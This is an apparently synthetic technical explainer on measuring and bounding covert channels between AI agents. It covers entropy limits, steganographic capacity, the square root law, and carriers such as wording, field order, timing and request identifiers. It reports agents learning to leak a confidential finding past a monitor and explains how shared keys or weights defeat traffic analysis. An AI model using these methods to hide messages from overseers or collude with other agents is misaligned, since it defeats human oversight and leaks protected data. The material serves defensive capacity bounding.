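# Measuring and bounding the capacity of covert channels between AI agents

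## What is a covert channel between AI agents, and what does its capacity mean?

A covert channel is a way of passing information through something not meant to carry that information. The term comes from computer security, where it described how programs leaked data through side effects, such as the load they put on a shared machine. AI agents (language models that work through a task in many steps, call software tools and pass work to each other) can also pass information covertly through ordinary messages, tool calls and files that people can read in full. A reader can check the explicit content of these, but it is much harder to check what one agent tells another by choosing between two acceptable messages.

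Suppose a company runs two agents. The first has read a confidential security audit. The second deals with an outside contractor and must not learn the result. Every evening the first agent sends the second a status report, which a person must approve. The report could read "The migration is complete and two tests remain open" or "Two tests remain open and the migration is complete". Both are true, and neither mentions the audit. But if the agents treat the first order as "the audit went well" and the second as "the audit went badly", the second agent can infer the result from the order. The person who approves the report can't find the result by reading it, because the information is in which of the two versions the first agent chose to send.

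The agent that hides the information is usually called the sender, the agent that reads it is the receiver, and the person or program that inspects the traffic between them is the monitor. The carrier is the feature that holds the hidden information, which in this example is the order of two clauses. The codebook is the shared rule that links each order to a meaning.

Current models can communicate covertly without much help. *Despite Instructions* (2026) began with agents that picked one of several public summaries and moved on to agents that wrote their own incident updates. The models' parameters stayed fixed, and nobody gave them a codebook. In the security setting, several pairings of models learned through repeated interaction to pass on a confidential finding, although their instructions forbade it and a monitor read every message. This result does not show that every pairing can do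 so, and it does not by itself establish the channel's capacity.

### Two older versions of the problem

Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, asked how a customer could let an untrusted program, the "service", work on private data without leaking that data to the service's owner. The service could simply write a file into its owner's directory or send the owner's program a message, but Lampson also listed routes that are harder to close. The owner has to see the bill, so the service can encode the customer's data in it. Lampson estimated that restricting the form of bills would reduce this leak to "a few bits or tens of bits", and that eliminating it would take much more drastic measures. The service can also vary how heavily it uses the machine, and another program running at the same time can detect the change in performance. This signal is noisy, but Lampson pointed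 out that suitable coding can transmit information reliably however faint the effect is, provided it is not zero.

Lampson used "covert" only for channels like the last one, which nobody intended to carry information at all. He classed the bill as a "legitimate" channel that the service misuses. An agent's status report would also be legitimate in his sense. The wider meaning, which covers both kinds of channel, fits AI agents better because most of what they exchange is legitimate traffic and capacity is calculated the same way for both.

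Lampson's remedy was "masking", in which the customer decides what goes into every channel. For example, she calculates the bill herself from published prices, and the owner may only accept or refuse it. For a channel such as machine load, the operating system has to make the program match the customer's specification, slowing it down if necessary. Lampson conceded that this could be inefficient and suggested a less demanding alternative for customers who can tolerate some leakage: bounding the capacity of the covert channels.

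For AI agents, the easier option of bounding a covert channel's capacity may be the only one left. Schroeder de Witt (2026), in *A Note on the Strategic Confinement Problem*, considers a customer who cannot produce the bill herself and can only judge whether it looks roughly plausible. She can no longer mask the channel, but she can still limit what the owner learns to at most the channel's estimated capacity multiplied by the number of messages. An agent's status report is similar to this bill, because an overseer who could write the report alone would have little need for the agent.

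The other origin is a story that Gustavus Simmons, a cryptographer at Sandia National Laboratories, devised in 1983. Two accomplices in separate prison cells may exchange letters, on condition that the warden can read everything in them. The warden knows they want to plan an escape and lets through only letters that look innocent, so the prisoners have to hide the plan inside such letters. The story was based on a real problem with equipment for verifying a ban on nuclear tests. The host of the equipment wanted to be sure that its messages contained only the agreed measurements.

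Simmons (1985), in *The Subliminal Channel and Digital Signatures*, described a one-bit channel much like the two status reports. The sender claims to have one secret encryption key but has two. Each key turns the agreed message into a different cipher, and both ciphers decrypt to the same message under the host's key. The host decrypts the cipher, finds the message he expected, and concludes that it conceals nothing. The receiver knows both secret keys, so he can work out which one the sender used and learn one extra bit. Simmons then showed that such channels can carry much more than one bit. In the two digital signature schemes he analysed, a third of the bits in a signed message carried the message, a third protected it against forgery, and the remaining third served no purpose. The sender and receiver could use that remaining third for a hidden message as long as the open one.

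| | Lampson's service | Simmons's prisoners | AI agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sender | the service program | the prisoner who writes | the agent that writes the report |
| Receiver | the service's owner | the prisoner who reads | the agent that reads the report |
| Monitor | the customer and the operating system | the warden | the overseer, or a program that inspects traffic |
| Approved traffic | the bill | the letters | messages, tool calls, files |
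| Hidden content | the customer's data | an escape plan | either kind |

The bottom row matters for measurement. The customer's data exists before the service runs, so an investigator can compare it with the bills to estimate how much of it leaked. The prisoners make up their plan themselves, so the warden has no copy to compare with the letters. AI agents could leak existing data or send each other messages they make up themselves.

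### What can carry the bits

*AgenticOS* (2026), a design for an operating system that runs AI agents, forbids them to exchange raw streams of bytes, and its designers still concede that they cannot remove every covert channel. The carriers they list, together with a few others, look like this:

- Wording: an agent can state one fact in many equally correct ways, and each of them can stand for something.
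- Choice among valid plans: when two ways of finishing a task are equally good, the one the agent takes is visible to every agent that works with the result.
- Field order: software usually reads a structured record the same way whatever order its fields come in, which leaves the order free for another use.
- Tool arguments: a search that asks for 50 results does the same job as one that asks for 51.
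- Timing: an agent can wait a shorter or a longer time between two calls.
- Length and presence: an agent can pad an output, or skip a call that it could have made.
- Images: small changes in colour values escape a human viewer but not a program that reads the numbers.

Such a list cannot be assumed complete. Older work on hidden messages assumed a fixed medium, such as a picture file. *Steganalysis of Adaptive Covert Collusion in Tool-Using Agent Populations* (2026) describes the carrier between agents as an open-ended space of messages, timings and tool actions that a capable model can reshape while it runs. Lampson already doubted that any rigorous method would find every channel in a system of even moderate complexity. A capacity figure therefore applies only to particular carriers. For example, a limit on how much information field order can carry does not limit how much timing can carry.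 If two carriers in the same message work independently, their capacities add.

### Counting in bits

The tools for putting a number on all this come from Shannon (1948), in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*. His starting point is entropy, a measure of how uncertain an outcome is before anyone sees it. If $X$ takes its possible values with probabilities $p_1, p_2, \ldots, p_n$, then

$$H(X) = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

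and the unit is the bit. An even choice between two wordings has an entropy of 1 bit, and an even choice among four has 2. Uneven choices have less: Shannon's example of four symbols with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8 comes to 1.75 bits. A sender that writes the same sentence every time has an entropy of zero and can tell the receiver nothing.

Now let $X$ be the signal the sender puts in and $Y$ what the receiver reads. Mutual information is the average number of bits by which seeing $Y$ reduces the uncertainty about $X$:

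$$I(X;Y) = H(X) - H(X \mid Y)$$

The last term is the average uncertainty about $X$ that remains after the receiver sees $Y$. It is zero if the receiver always reads the signal correctly, so all of $H(X)$ gets through. If $Y$ is independent of $X$, the two terms are equal and no information gets through.

Mutual information depends on how often the sender uses each signal. Capacity removes that dependence by taking the best case for the sender:

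$$C = \max_{p(x)} I(X;Y)$$

Shannon's theorem for noisy channels shows that some codes can make errors as rare as one likes at any rate below $C$, and that no code can do so at a rate above $C$. The second result is more useful to a defender because a proven upper bound on $C$ applies to every possible code, including those nobody has thought of yet.

Take the two status reports again, and suppose the receiver misreads the signal one time in ten, at random, perhaps because a program between the agents sometimes rewrites the sentence. MacKay (2003) works through this case in his textbook on information theory. The capacity is $1 - h(0.1)$, where

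$$h(f) = f \log_2 \frac{1}{f} + (1-f)\log_2 \frac{1}{1-f}$$

is the entropy of an event with probability $f$. For $f = 0.1$ the two terms are 0.332 and 0.137, which makes 0.469. The channel therefore carries about 0.53 bits per report.

If a receiving agent guesses a yes/no secret with 90% accuracy, the channel carries just over half a bit per use, not 0.9 bits, because the receiver does not know which guesses are wrong. Shannon gave the example of a line that sends 1,000 binary symbols a second and garbles 1% of them. Subtracting the errors gives 990 bits per second, but the correct figure is 919. At 50% errors, subtraction would give 500 bits per second, even though the receiver could do just as well by tossing a coin. By Shannon's formula, a signal misread 40% of the time carries only 0.03 bits per use. A signal misread 90% of the time carries as much as one misread 10% of the time, because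 a receiver that knows the error rate can reverse every reading.

### From one message to a day's traffic

Half a bit per message adds up over many messages, though it may be harmless in a single one. Suppose an episode, meaning one complete run of a joint task, has 40 messages, and the company runs 500 episodes a day (both figures are invented for illustration). At 0.53 bits per message, the channel can carry about 21 bits per episode and 10,600 bits per day, enough for roughly two hundred words of plain text without compression.

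Even the channel that is misread 40% of the time can carry about 580 bits a day at this volume, enough to send a 128-bit encryption key more than four times. These figures illustrate Lampson's remark about faint effects, since noise reduces a channel's capacity but only complete noise brings it to zero.

The simplest way to reduce errors from noise is to send the same signal several times and have the receiver take a majority vote. If 10% of signals are misread, three repetitions lower the error rate to 2.8%. If 40% are misread, it takes about a hundred repetitions to reach 2%. MacKay calculates that lowering the error rate of the 10% channel to one in a million billion would take about sixty repetitions per bit. By Shannon's theorem, the same reliability is possible with about two uses of the channel per bit, because a good code spreads many bits over many uses together instead of repeating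 each one. But such codes may need very long blocks, so two agents with one secret and a dozen messages cannot use them. In a short episode, the number of bits that arrive reliably will therefore usually be well below capacity times the number of messages, although that product is still a valid upper limit.

The daily total is valid only if the errors are independent and the receiver can collect what it has read. If a rewriting program always turns both versions of the report into the same sentence, 20,000 repetitions carry no more information than one, which is none. Collecting what it has read requires the receiver to have memory, and Lampson's first requirement for a confined program was that it keep no memory between calls. If the company wipes the receiver's memory after every episode and leaves it no file for notes, the 10,600 bits become 500 separate portions of about 21 bits, and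 no single run of the receiver holds more than one portion.

### Capacity, achieved rate, leakage and harm

Discussions of covert channels often slide between four different quantities. The audit example, with its 10% misreadings, gives a different answer for each.

The channel's capacity is 0.53 bits per report. Capacity is a property of the channel, including any defences in place, and does not depend on whether any agent is trying to use it.

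The achieved rate is how much information a particular pair of agents actually passes per report. If the sender uses clause order on only one evening in five, the rate is at most 0.11 bits per report. The achieved rate can never exceed the capacity, so measuring it gives a lower bound on the capacity. It doesn't give an upper bound, because a pair that passes nothing may only have failed to find a code in the rounds it had. Some pairings in *Despite Instructions* learned to leak, so another pairing's failure to leak is weak evidence of low capacity.

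Leakage concerns one particular secret, and it depends on what the receiver knew already. Suppose audits go badly one time in ten and the receiver is aware of this. The result then holds only 0.47 bits of uncertainty to begin with. A report in the agreed code removes 0.21 bits of that on average, well under the capacity, because the sender has to send "went well" nine times out of ten and so makes poor use of the channel. This is not nothing: when the receiver reads "went badly", the probability of a bad audit jumps from 10% to 50%. But however often the sender repeats the same result, the leakage about it cannot pass 0.47 bits. A sender could also fill the channel to capacity with something else entirely and leak nothing about the audit. (There is more than one way to score leakage; one-guess leakage, for instance, looks only at the receiver's chance of naming the secret in a single try.)

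Harm results when the receiver acts on the information, and it is not measured in bits. One bit can reveal that an audit went badly or only a trivial preference of the sender's. Schroeder de Witt argues that a tight limit on leakage need not limit the worst harm at all.

### What the agents share beforehand

Each of these numbers depends on both the messages and what the sender and receiver have in common before the first message.

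A shared secret key makes the largest difference to the monitor. Suppose both agents hold a list of random coin tosses, one for each evening, and the sender swaps the meaning of the two clause orders whenever the toss is heads. The receiver undoes the swap. A monitor who has guessed the carrier, and who has a full record of every audit and every report, will still find each clause order equally often after good audits and bad ones. Writing $S$ for the secret (here with good and bad equally likely), $M$ for the message and $K$ for the key, and leaving misreadings aside,

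$$I(S;M) = 0 \quad \text{but} \quad I(S;M \mid K) = 1$$

An estimate based on the traffic alone can be zero even when the channel carries a full bit. Simmons's signature schemes rely on the same difference between what the receiver and outsiders know. The sender gives the receiver a secret number in advance, and outsiders without it cannot tell whether a signature contains a hidden message.

A codebook without a key protects the agents less, because a monitor who works it out can read their messages. But the agents may not need to agree on a codebook explicitly. Schroeder de Witt cites Schelling points, the options that separate parties pick without consulting each other because those options stand out. Two models with much the same knowledge of the world may pick the same options, and so share part of a codebook without having agreed on it.

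A receiver with the same weights as the sender (the numbers that training fixes in a model) can calculate how likely the sender was to write each possible sentence. Some of the strongest hiding schemes require this. Schroeder de Witt describes one that no statistical test can detect if the receiver can at least partly model the sender's output probabilities and the two share a secret key. A company that runs many copies of one model meets the first requirement without intending to. The second may be easier to meet than it sounds, since he also cites work by Vaikuntanathan and Zamir in which two agents agree on a key within their innocent-looking messages, as long as those messages contain enough randomness.

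Agents can also share a history, which the pairings in *Despite Instructions* relied on. Experience with a particular sender let the receiver extract information that it otherwise missed. A test that pairs the sender with a new receiver, or with a monitor's model in its place, can therefore measure a much smaller leak than the receiver in daily use would get from the same messages. To reproduce the larger leak, the test has to reproduce the history. An upper bound has to assume that the agents already share whatever key, codebook, weights and history would serve them best.

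## How many bits could one message carry at most?

A choice between the two status reports can carry at most one bit. An agent that writes its own reports can choose from many more versions, and the limit depends on how many of them it can use in practice.

### If the sender need not look innocent

Language models write text in tokens, which are whole words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Suppose the vocabulary has 131,072 tokens and the sender may pick any of them at every position. That is $2^{17}$ options, so one token carries at most 17 bits and a message of 300 tokens at most 5,100. No code can do better, because mutual information cannot exceed the entropy of the sender's signal, and a signal with $n$ possible values has the most entropy when all of them are equally likely:

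$$I(X;Y) \le H(X) \le \log_2 n$$

A message that used all 17 bits per token would be a random string of word fragments, and anyone who read it would block it. The calculation must therefore account for what the monitor lets through. *Capacity of Steganographic Channels* (Harmsen and Pearlman, 2008) treats capacity as a property of both the channel and its detector. In one example, the detector blocks any binary string in which more than half of the digits are ones. Of the 16 possible four-digit strings, 11 pass. Without noise, the sender can therefore convey $\log_2 11$ bits, or about 3.5, instead of 4.

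This detector only checks whether a string is allowed, so the sender can use the 11 strings in any proportions. A monitor that keeps records could also compare each string's observed frequency with its expected frequency.

### If the sender must look exactly like an innocent one

To pass every comparison of that kind, the sender has to match the cover distribution, which is the set of probabilities with which an innocent sender would produce each possible message. In steganography, the study of hiding messages inside innocent-looking material, this is the condition for perfect security. *Computing Low-Entropy Couplings for Large-Support Distributions* (2024) uses Christian Cachin's definition, which requires texts with a hidden message to have exactly the same distribution as texts without one.

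The same condition caps the number of bits. Let $C$ be the message an innocent sender would have written, and let $S$, $M$ and $K$ again stand for the secret, the message actually sent and the key. Then

$$I(S;M \mid K) \le H(M \mid K) \le H(M) = H(C)$$

The first step holds because the information a receiver gets from a message cannot exceed the receiver's prior uncertainty about that message. The second holds because knowing the key cannot, on average, increase uncertainty. The final equality is the condition for perfect security. A perfectly hidden message therefore never carries more bits than the entropy of the innocent message it replaces. *Constructing Perfect Steganographic Systems* (2008) calls this limit the maximal possible capacity. It describes a system that approaches the limit as the blocks of text grow longer, for sources in which each symbol depends on a limited number of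 earlier ones.

The entropy of a text is the uncertainty about its first token, plus the uncertainty about the second given the first, and so on. Most of these terms are small. If a model gives one token a probability of 90% and another 10%, that position has an entropy of only 0.47 bits, however large the vocabulary is.

Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, express this as the effective number of next tokens a model chooses between, which is 2 raised to the entropy per token in bits. They found that the training that turns a raw model into an assistant typically cuts this number by a factor of 2 to 5, which lowers the ceiling by 1 to 2.3 bits per token. At the start of some outputs, the number fell from 12 to 1.2, which means entropy fell from 3.6 bits per token to about 0.26.

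The number tends to fall further as a text goes on and the model has more of its own writing to continue from, but unexpected material raises it again. When Yang and colleagues replaced the model's earlier text with random tokens, the number jumped and then declined again. They also gave models a task, a partial plan and one message of feedback from the environment. The number was higher when the feedback invalidated part of the plan than when it confirmed it, though the difference was smaller in heavily tuned models. Agents regularly read tool results, some of them unexpected, so entropy measured on ordinary chat prompts may underestimate the entropy of agents' output.

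A sender that can make only small changes to someone else's text before passing it on can send fewer hidden bits. *Perfectly Secure Steganography* shows that the limit in this case is the entropy of the outgoing text given the original. An agent that lightly edits a colleague's report before forwarding it is in roughly this position.

### Why a sender can get close to the ceiling

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and separate sampling software then uses a random number to draw one. A well-encrypted message looks like a series of random numbers to anyone without the key. If the encrypted message replaces the random numbers, the text still looks like ordinary model output. A receiver with the same model, context and key can recover the hidden message from the tokens.

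A token of probability $p$ gives the receiver $-\log_2 p$ bits of the hidden message. A token with a probability of 1/4 narrows the possible hidden messages to about a quarter, which is worth 2 bits. A token with a probability of 99% rules out almost none of them and is worth 0.014 bits. The average of $-\log_2 p$ over everything the model might write is the entropy, and in principle a hidden message can use all of it.

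In practice, a very short secret can leave some of a message's capacity unused. Suppose the sender chooses between a word with 90% probability and one with 10%, a choice that can convey at most 0.47 bits. If the secret is a single fair bit, preserving those probabilities means using the likelier word every time for one value of the bit and four fifths of the time for the other. The receiver then learns only 0.11 bits. With ten equally likely secrets, nine can share the likelier word while the tenth gets the rarer one, and the receiver learns the full 0.47 bits. *Computing Low-Entropy Couplings for Large-Support Distributions* gives the general rule that, among perfectly secure methods, the one that conveys the most information pairs secrets with texts so that their joint entropy is as low as possible.

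The text also has to arrive unchanged. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, note that schemes that assume this can hide almost as many bits as the response has entropy. They contrast these schemes with watermarks, which have to survive editing. Even the highest-throughput watermarks carry about one bit per block of text with roughly 128 bits of entropy.

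Someone also has to control the sampling software. Rinberg and colleagues consider an attacker who has taken over the server that runs the model. An agent that only writes text lacks that control, so the rates below are weak evidence of how much agents can send by themselves.

### What recent schemes reach

Pang and Bai (2026) compared their scheme with seven others in *Provably Secure Steganography Based on List Decoding*. "Provably secure" here means that no efficient program without the key can distinguish the texts from ordinary output, provided the scheme's random-number generator is sound. They used three models of about 7 billion parameters each, prompted them from a collection of user instructions, and generated 1,000 texts of up to 800 tokens for each test. The temperature, which controls how evenly a model spreads its probabilities, was 1.0, and the models could use their full vocabulary.

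A second comparison comes from Yan and Murawaki's *Efficient Provably Secure Linguistic Steganography via Range Coding* (2026). They also used the full vocabulary at the same temperature, but had older models continue the first ten words of web pages. The table gives the results for each pair's own scheme. The last column multiplies the measured entropy by 300.

| Comparison | Model | Entropy (bits per token) | Hidden bits per token | Share of entropy used | Ceiling for 300 tokens |
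|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pang and Bai | Llama 3 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 99.24% | 202 bits |
| Pang and Bai | Mistral v0.3 | 0.80 | 0.79 | 98.35% | 241 bits |
| Pang and Bai | Qwen2 | 1.59 | 1.60 | 99.06% | 477 bits |
| Yan and Murawaki | Llama 2 | 3.52 | 3.57 | 101.41% | 1,056 bits |
| Yan and Murawaki | OPT-1.3b | 4.67 | 4.70 | 100.67% | 1,401 bits |
| Yan and Murawaki | GPT-2 | 5.93 | 5.93 | 99.98% | 1,779 bits |

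The values above 100% are consistent with the ceiling, which applies to the average over everything a model might write. A finite sample can contain slightly more information than that average, and Yan and Murawaki attribute their excess to this. Pang and Bai calculate the share by dividing the hidden bits by the information content of the texts actually generated, so in their rows the share is not exactly the ratio of the previous two columns.

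Older schemes left more of the entropy unused. On the same three models, Meteor, a scheme from 2021, used 54% to 63% of it, and the basic version of Discop, from 2023, used 40% to 48%. Both recover hidden bits from one token at a time, which wastes much of the entropy when one token is far more likely than the rest. The newer scheme lets the receiver keep a list of hidden messages still possible and narrow it down over many tokens. *A Comprehensive Survey on Linguistic Steganography* (2026) also reports nearly full use of the entropy for a recent method. A defender should therefore take the entropy as the limit and not assume that a scheme will use much less.

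The differences between models are much larger than the differences between good schemes. Llama 3 answering instructions had less than a fifth of the entropy per token of Llama 2 continuing web pages. The prompt and the settings matter too. In *L2 · M = C2 Large Language Models Are Covert Channels*, Gaure, Koffas and colleagues (2025) asked Llama 2, again with 7 billion parameters, for a humorous story in the style of Shakespeare. They raised the temperature slightly, excluded the least likely tokens, and measured an average of about 1.15 bits per token. Llama 2's vocabulary of 32,000 tokens would allow almost 15 bits per token.

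So there is no single figure for the entropy of text. All the models in the table are also small by current standards. A company that wants a ceiling for its own agents would have to measure it on their actual traffic.

### Order, plans and delays

For the other carriers, counting the options is enough. If $m$ plans are equally acceptable, the choice among them carries at most $\log_2 m$ bits. A record with $n$ fields has $n!$ possible field orders, which gives $\log_2(n!)$ bits. If the receiver can tell $k$ delays apart, one delay carries at most $\log_2 k$ bits.

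The count for ordering also appears in work on perfectly secure steganography. *Provably Secure Universal Steganographic Systems*, by Ryabko and Ryabko, considers sources that produce each letter independently. In such a source every order of the same letters is equally likely, so a sender can choose the order freely without changing the statistics. With a large enough alphabet, their system approaches $\log_2(n!)/n$ hidden bits per letter for blocks of $n$ letters. For eight letters, or eight fields, that is 1.9 bits each.

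Counting the options gives the limit for a sender that may use them all equally often. A sender that has to match an innocent one is again limited by entropy, which can be far lower. Suppose there are four valid plans, but an innocent agent picks the first 85% of the time and each of the others 5% of the time. The choice can then carry at most 0.85 bits instead of 2. Field order may carry even less, because an agent filling in a form will probably follow the form's order. If it always does, the entropy is zero and a single reordered record stands out.

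For delays, $k$ depends on how precisely the receiver can measure them. Suppose the sender can send a message in any of sixteen time slots. If the network sometimes shifts a message by one slot in either direction, the sender can use only every third slot if the receiver is never to mistake one for another. This reduces $k$ from 16 to 6, and the most the delay can carry from 4 bits to 2.6.

### One message worked through

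Suppose an agent sends a 300-token message with a structured record attached. The text has an entropy of 0.6717 bits per token, the value Pang and Bai measured for Llama 3. The record has eight fields, which an innocent agent would be equally likely to list in any order. The agent has just chosen one of four equally good plans, and the receiver can see which. The agent can send the message in any of sixteen time slots, and the receiver can identify the slot without error.

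| Carrier | Calculation | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| Wording | 300 × 0.6717 | 201.5 |
| Field order | log₂ 40,320 | 15.3 |
| Choice of plan | log₂ 4 | 2.0 |
| Timing | log₂ 16 | 4.0 |
| Sum | | 222.8 |

The total of 223 bits is more than enough for a 128-bit encryption key. Forty such messages, the length of the episode in the earlier example, could carry about 8,900 bits, while the clause-order channel carried about 21. With Qwen2's entropy, the single message could carry almost 500 bits. If the sender's text could look like anything at all, the message could carry 5,121 bits.

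However, 222.8 bits is only an upper limit, because the carriers may depend on one another. Writing $T$, $O$, $P$ and $D$ for text, order, plan and delay,

$$H(T,O,P,D) \le H(T) + H(O) + H(P) + H(D)$$

and the two sides are equal only if all four are independent. Suppose the text always describes the plan that the agent carried out. A receiver that has read the text then learns nothing new from the plan, so its 2 bits are already part of the 201.5 and the total falls to 220.8. If the text also discusses the eight fields in the order in which the record lists them, another 15.3 bits disappear. In the extreme case the text determines everything else and the total is 201.5.

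Adding up the carriers' entropies, or their option counts in bits, gives a valid upper bound, but adding up leaks measured separately on each carrier can give a total that is too low. For example, the sender can use a coin toss as a key, as with the two clause orders. It signals the toss through field order and uses timing to send the secret bit scrambled by the toss. Separate measurements would each find zero bits, but a receiver that reads both carriers gets the whole bit.

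### Why low-entropy text is not automatically safe

Wording accounts for nine tenths of the total in this example. An operator could set the temperature to zero, which makes the model pick the most likely token every time. If the sender has to match this behaviour, the entropy of the text given its context is zero, but the field order, the plan and the time slot still offer 21.3 bits. In short messages, these three offer more than the wording does even without this change. At Llama 3's rate, the wording of a 20-token status line carries about 13 bits.

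Tool arguments can hold much more than that. Many systems attach a random identifier to each request to track it. If the agent chooses the identifier itself, 32 hexadecimal digits can hold 128 bits, almost two thirds as much as the 300 tokens of text. Innocent identifiers are also random, so an encrypted message in place of one looks no different. A numerical argument usually holds less. If any of sixteen values would work, the argument can hold at most 4 bits, but if an innocent agent would nearly always choose a round number, a sender trying to avoid detection can send almost nothing.

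Average entropy also gives little information about the traffic around the text. Pang and Bai point out that their scheme hides only what is in the content, not network metadata or traffic patterns. A monitor can use those patterns to spot unusual behaviour, but two agents can also use them to send hidden information if nobody has fixed when and how often messages go out.

The entropy ceiling applies only if the sender has to match the innocent distribution. If the monitor checks only that a report is readable and true, the sender can use any acceptable wording as often as it likes, including wordings the model would rarely produce. With an average of four acceptable options per token, 300 tokens would carry 600 bits, about three times the ceiling for Llama 3. How far a sender can depart from the innocent distribution depends on what the monitor compares and how many messages it sees.

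## How does the need to stay undetected limit the bits?

Suppose innocent agents mention the migration first in 80% of their status reports and the open tests first in the other 20%. A sender that hides an encrypted message in the clause order will mention the migration first only half the time, because encrypted bits are equally likely to be 0 or 1. A single report isn't enough to detect this, but over a hundred reports, a monitor will count about 50 that mention the migration first instead of the expected 80 or so.

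The sender can reduce this risk by using the channel in only a few reports and writing the rest as an innocent agent would. The number of reports it can use depends on how well any monitor could tell the resulting traffic from innocent traffic.

### Detection as a statistical test

Cachin (1998), in *An Information-Theoretic Model for Steganography*, treated the monitor's task as a hypothesis test, in which it decides whether the traffic came from the cover distribution, $P_0$, or the hiding sender's distribution, $P_1$. The monitor can accuse an innocent sender (a false alarm, with probability $\alpha$) or miss a guilty one (with probability $\beta$). A monitor that ignores the traffic and accuses a tenth of all senders at random has $\alpha = 0.1$ and $\beta = 0.9$. Its error rates add up to 1 whatever share it accuses. A monitor's advantage over guessing is therefore $1 - \alpha - \beta$,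 which is its detection rate minus its false alarm rate.

Cachin measured the security of a hiding method by the relative entropy between the two distributions:

$$D(P_0 \,\|\, P_1) = \sum_m P_0(m) \ln \frac{P_0(m)}{P_1(m)}$$

The logarithm measures how strongly message $m$ favors innocence over guilt, and $D$ is its average over innocent messages. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat, which equals 1.44 bits. If the sender uses the clause order in every report, each report contributes 0.19 nats. $D$ is zero only when the two distributions are identical, which is the condition for perfect security from the previous section.

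Relative entropy limits every test the monitor could run. The best possible advantage equals the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of probabilities. Pinsker's inequality limits that distance in turn:

$$1 - \alpha - \beta \;\le\; \frac{1}{2}\sum_m |P_0(m) - P_1(m)| \;\le\; \sqrt{\frac{D}{2}}$$

The sender can keep the monitor's advantage below 0.1 by keeping the total divergence below 0.02 nats over all the traffic the monitor sees.

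The limit is even tighter for a monitor that can afford few false alarms. At a false alarm rate of 1%, Pinsker's inequality would still permit a detection rate of 11%. Ker (2010), in *Capacity of (Imperfect) Stegosystems*, starts instead from the fact that processing data cannot increase relative entropy. The monitor's verdict is itself a processed form of the traffic, so

$$\alpha \ln \frac{\alpha}{1-\beta} + (1-\alpha)\ln\frac{1-\alpha}{\beta} \;\le\; D$$

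With 1% false alarms and 0.02 nats, this gives a detection rate of at most 4.4%.

### The square root law

Now let the sender alter only a fraction $g$ of its reports, and let the shared key determine which ones. The monitor can't tell the altered reports from the rest, so it sees a mixture of the two. If $Q$ is the distribution of an altered report (here 50:50), then $P_1 = (1-g)P_0 + gQ$, and for small $g$ each report contributes

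$$D \approx \frac{g^2}{2}\sum_m \frac{(Q(m)-P_0(m))^2}{P_0(m)}$$

There is no term proportional to $g$, because whatever probability the sender adds to one clause order it takes from the other, and to a first approximation the two effects cancel. In the example the sum is 0.5625, so each report contributes about $0.28\,g^2$ nats. The relative entropy of independent messages adds up, which makes the total $0.28\,n g^2$ for $n$ reports. Setting this equal to 0.02 gives $g \approx 0.27/\sqrt{n}$, and the number of altered reports is

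$$n g \approx 0.27\sqrt{n}$$

Each altered report carries at most one bit, so this is also the payload in bits.

| Reports | Altered reports allowed | Resulting shift in the count | Usual variation in the count | Bits if the sender matches the 80:20 split exactly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.7 | 0.8 | 4 | 72 |
| 10,000 | 27 | 8 | 40 | 7,219 |
| 1,000,000 | 267 | 80 | 400 | 721,928 |

The middle columns show why a hundredfold increase in traffic allows only ten times the payload. The "usual variation" is one standard deviation in how often innocent agents mention the migration first, and it grows with the square root of the number of reports. The sender has to keep its effect on the count to a small, fixed share of that variation. If it instead altered one report in a hundred, it would shift the count by 30 in 10,000 reports, which is hard to notice, but by 3,000 in a million reports,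 which is 7.5 times the usual variation.

This is the square root law of steganography. After an empirical study in 2004, Ker suspected that safe payloads grow more slowly than the traffic, and he proved a first version of the law in 2006. His simplest version, like the clause-order example, involves independent binary choices, a few of which follow a different probability. If the payload grows faster than $\sqrt{n}$, a monitor that only counts becomes arbitrarily accurate as the traffic grows. If the payload grows more slowly than $\sqrt{n}$, the accuracy of every monitor approaches that of guessing.

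*The square root law of steganographic capacity* (Ker, Pevný and colleagues, 2008) also measured detectability with four detection methods, across many payload and cover sizes, and found close agreement with the law. The choices in real text depend on each other, though. *The square root law of steganographic capacity for Markov covers* (Filler, Ker and Fridrich, 2009) extended the proof to covers in which each element depends on the one before it. Such covers are still much simpler than a language model's output, so for agents the law is better supported as a rule of thumb than as a theorem.

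The figure of 27 bits in 10,000 reports also depends on this way of coding. A sender that first sees what an innocent agent would have written can encode information in which reports it changes. Half of the 27 altered reports would have come out the same anyway, so the same disturbance allows about 13 reversals. The choice of where to place 13 reversals among 10,000 reports can encode about 140 bits. For a million reports the figure is about 1,900 bits, nearly fourteen times as much instead of ten. Bash, Goeckel and Towsley (2012), in *Limits of Reliable Communication with Low Probability of Detection on AWGN Channels*, attribute this extra factor, which grows with the logarithm of $n$, to the receiver seeing the message without noise.

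Bash and colleagues studied a radio transmitter that hides a weak signal in background noise, sent to a receiver that also has to deal with noise. In this case the extra factor disappears, and the limit is again proportional to $\sqrt{n}$. If the transmitter sends more than that, either the monitor will almost certainly detect it or the receiver can't decode reliably, however long a secret the transmitter and receiver share. They also note that the channel's capacity in Shannon's sense is zero, because the bits per use shrink towards zero as $n$ grows, even though the total grows without limit. Multiplying a fixed capacity by the number of messages, as in the daily totals earlier, therefore overestimates what this kind of sender can pass undetected.

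### Senders that escape the law

The last column of the table describes a sender that knows the 80:20 split and reproduces it exactly. Its divergence is zero however many reports the monitor collects, so it can keep sending up to the entropy ceiling of 0.72 bits per report indefinitely.

Wang, Wornell and Zheng (2015), in *Fundamental Limits of Communication with Low Probability of Detection*, worked out when this is possible on a noisy channel. Their transmitter sends a fixed "off" signal when it isn't sending a message, and noise turns that signal into a distribution of received signals. If the transmitter can mix its other signals so that they produce the same distribution, it can communicate at a constant rate. If no mixture does so, the square root law applies. In one of their examples, the capacity is the same as it would be without a monitor. Clause order would work the same way if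 innocent agents put either clause first equally often, because an encrypted message would then produce the same distribution of clause orders in every report.

Timing can be another exception. *Low Probability of Detection Communication* (2019) reports that a sender can achieve a constant rate through the timing of items in a queue, given a shared key with a high enough rate.

Filler and colleagues thought it unlikely that anyone would ever build a perfectly secure system for covers as complex as pictures and recordings, since neither side knows their distribution perfectly. Language models undermine that argument, because a sender that controls the sampling software has the cover distribution at each step. The sender's output can match the monitor's standard for innocent text exactly only if that standard is the same model with the same context and settings. If the standard comes from human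 writing or an older version of the model, some divergence remains, but a copy of the new model that hides no message would diverge too.

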